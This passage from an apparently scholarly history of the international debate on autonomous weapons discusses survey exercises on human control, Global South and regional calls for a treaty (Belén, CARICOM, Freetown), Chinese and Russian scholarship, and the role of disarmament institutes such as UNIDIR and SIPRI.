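Few respondents chose either extreme. As a group, they were most willing to let machines find and track targets, and wanted the strictest control over the strike itself. But when the target's location was known and civilians were in little or no danger, they split almost evenly among the four options for the strike. Lawyers were generally more cautious than soldiers and engineers. Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that a system that carries out every step without human control is not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. The claim about technical feasibility is hard to reconcile with the Harpy, which could already find and attack a radar by itself.

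The organisers meant the scores to start discussion, not to serve as statistics, and they excluded decision-support systems. The appendix names only 71 of the 75 countries, including Russia and the United States but not China, Israel or Pakistan. The exercises gave many smaller states practical experience of the subject before the December 2021 review conference. That conference did not start negotiations, so the exercises had limited influence on the diplomacy.

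Attending regularly was harder. In *Norm-making and the Global South*, Bode (2019) counted which members of the CCW made formal contributions to its seven meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2019. Of the 72 members from the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, 39 contributed (54 per cent), compared with 35 of the other 53 members (66 per cent). *Strained missions*, based on interviews with diplomats, describes small states in the Global South that feel threatened by these weapons but lack the staff and expertise to follow the talks. Some countries, such as Egypt and Indonesia, could not have spoken as members because they had not joined the treaty.

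### The states that first asked for a ban

English-language accounts tend to begin with Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon and the open letters from AI researchers, and give less attention to the governments that took up the demand of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Pakistan was the first, on 30 May 2013, five weeks after the campaign's launch. Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Cuba followed in May 2014. The campaign's *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) lists 30 such governments, of which only Austria and the Holy See are European.

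Bode writes that many diplomats from the Global South at first saw autonomous weapons as science fiction that did not concern them. Pakistan was an exception, partly because it had experienced American drone strikes. By 2018 the Global South's contributions to the meetings had doubled. That April the African states jointly called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" to let machines decide who lives or dies. Bode argues that the Global South had taken the lead, as Norway had on cluster munitions and Canada on landmines.

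This is a good argument about political pressure. The campaign needed governments to make its case in the official meetings, and most of those that did were from the Global South. But these governments largely adopted ideas that others had produced, and many came to base their position on Article 36's idea of meaningful human control. Their support also gave the campaign little leverage over the states that make the weapons.

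They were also less united than their joint statements suggest. The campaign counted the 125 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group founded by states outside the Cold War blocs, as having called for a ban since 2018. A Philippine diplomat interviewed for *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Hoppenbrouwers, 2024) said the movement had not been very active in the expert group because its members disagreed. India thinks existing law is enough, and Turkey also opposes new law. Pakistan still wants legal limits, but it worries about India's programme and is spending money on military AI itself. Most of the 13 states that opposed or abstained on the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, in 2023, were from the Global South.

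In April 2018 China joined the list of countries supporting a ban, but only on the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. Hoppenbrouwers adds that China's definition of these weapons is too narrow to cover those that armies are likely to field. China could therefore side with smaller states with little effect on its own programme.

### Regional conferences from Costa Rica to Sierra Leone

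In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons. In the Belén Communiqué, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. Diplomats from 13 other countries, including the United States and Russia, attended as observers. A week earlier, the United States had proposed a voluntary declaration on military AI, and the first REAIM summit had ended with a non-binding call to action. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* describes the Belén text as much stronger than either, but its two writers work for Human Rights Watch and were not neutral.

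Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* says the meeting mattered because it made it normal to work on the subject outside the CCW and involved Caribbean states that had no seat there. That September, the Caribbean Community adopted its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, its members promised to work for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate the rest. The Red Cross had published nearly the same formula in Geneva in 2021.

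The Philippines held a meeting for the Indo-Pacific in December 2023. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023) presents it mainly as a way for the region to be heard. West Africa went further in April 2024, when the regional bloc ECOWAS met in Sierra Leone. Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that the bloc adopted a communiqué, in English, French and Portuguese, calling for the urgent negotiation of a treaty. ECOWAS's *Freetown Communique* (2024) cites both the Belén and the Caribbean texts, so the regions were learning from each other as well as from Geneva.

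These conferences came ten years after the debate began and added little to the content of the proposed treaty, but they changed who took part in the debate and where it was held. Hoppenbrouwers thinks that regional commitments make it harder for a government to change its mind when its security worsens, which is plausible but untested. The conferences also helped prepare the way for the votes in New York, but they did not change the position of any major military power.

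### Chinese and Russian scholarship

Chinese authors began writing about military AI almost as early as SIPRI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese-language articles from 1988 to 2022. In the earliest, Qian Xiaojiang urged China to start studying AI systems that support military decisions, because the Americans were ahead. Few articles followed until 2015, when Chinese strategists started reacting to a new American plan to stay ahead through advanced technology. Interest grew again in 2016 after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a leading player of the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo works and how an army could use it.

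The authors were mostly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and nearly all urged China to adopt military AI quickly. They referred to the United States more often than to all other countries combined. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who were among the few to urge caution, warned in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the Chinese armed forces.

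The sample probably exaggerates this enthusiasm. It included only articles whose titles contained the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military", which would miss most articles about autonomous weapons and arms control. One such article in a Chinese journal, *Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance*, reviews the disputes over definitions, ethics and security, and notes how quickly arms control on this subject had moved. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the think tank CSET, however, offers some support for the larger study. It covers 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022, whose authors saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but also wrote about the obstacles.

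Chinese work on human control engages with the Geneva debate. In a Chinese-language paper that cites the 2020 report by SIPRI and the Red Cross, Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that pressure from campaigners and developing countries gradually led the United States and its allies to accept "human control". The paper's own evidence is mixed, since the joint position that five of these countries submitted in 2021 still stressed "human judgement". In a 2024 glossary that draws on two decades of Chinese scholars' views, Tsinghua CISS holds that people should keep the ability to intervene as weapons become more autonomous. The Chinese government's own position is less clear. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relationship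 between people and machines, even though it has repeatedly backed a legal ban.

Little of this work seems to have influenced the debate in Geneva, where the main concepts came from English-language texts. Western researchers have begun to translate and summarise the work. For example, the European Leadership Network (2023) published an annotated bibliography of Chinese writing on AI in nuclear command. But they have mostly read it to learn what China intends, and seldom for ideas about how to limit the weapons.

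Russian scholarship is harder to trace. Three Soviet authors wrote the chapter on disarmament in SIPRI's 1987 book, and Petr Topychkanov, a Russian specialist, co-wrote SIPRI's 2020 report on nuclear risk. The Swedish institute published both works in English. *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (Bode, Huelss et al., 2023) compares Chinese, Russian and American practices rather than the three countries' scholarship. Russia has shaped the debate far more through its diplomats' vetoes than through published research.

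### Distance from the AI laboratories, or a disarmament mandate

The evidence mostly suggests that the institutes in Geneva and Stockholm noticed military AI because studying weapons was their job. UNIDIR has existed since 1980 to study disarmament, and SIPRI since 1966 to study conflict and armaments. Their distance from the English-speaking AI laboratories, which were preoccupied with superintelligence, might have helped, but both institutes would have taken an interest in a new kind of weapon wherever they were.

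Comparing organisations by location and purpose supports this. Human Rights Watch in New York and Article 36 in Britain were close to the laboratories in language and culture, but they had experience campaigning against weapons and acted before UNIDIR did. The Chinese defence authors were far from the English-speaking laboratories and had no disarmament mandate. They wrote a great deal about military AI, mostly about how to expand its use.

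A mandate was not essential, however. The four founders of ICRAC were university academics, and only some of their work was about arms control. The Future of Life Institute had no disarmament mandate either, yet its *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) opened with the Belén Communiqué, followed by an interview with Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher. These cases suggest that people without a mandate could choose to take up the subject, while the staff of a disarmament institute would have had to justify ignoring it.

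Mandates also explain who kept working on the subject. An academic can move on to another topic, but governments wanted papers from UNIDIR for the next session. The drawback was that the diplomats' agenda influenced what the institute studied. UNIDIR published *Modernizing Arms Control* in 2020, on whether states might need to regulate AI in military decision-making, but its largest exercises, which began that September, covered only the weapons the CCW was discussing.
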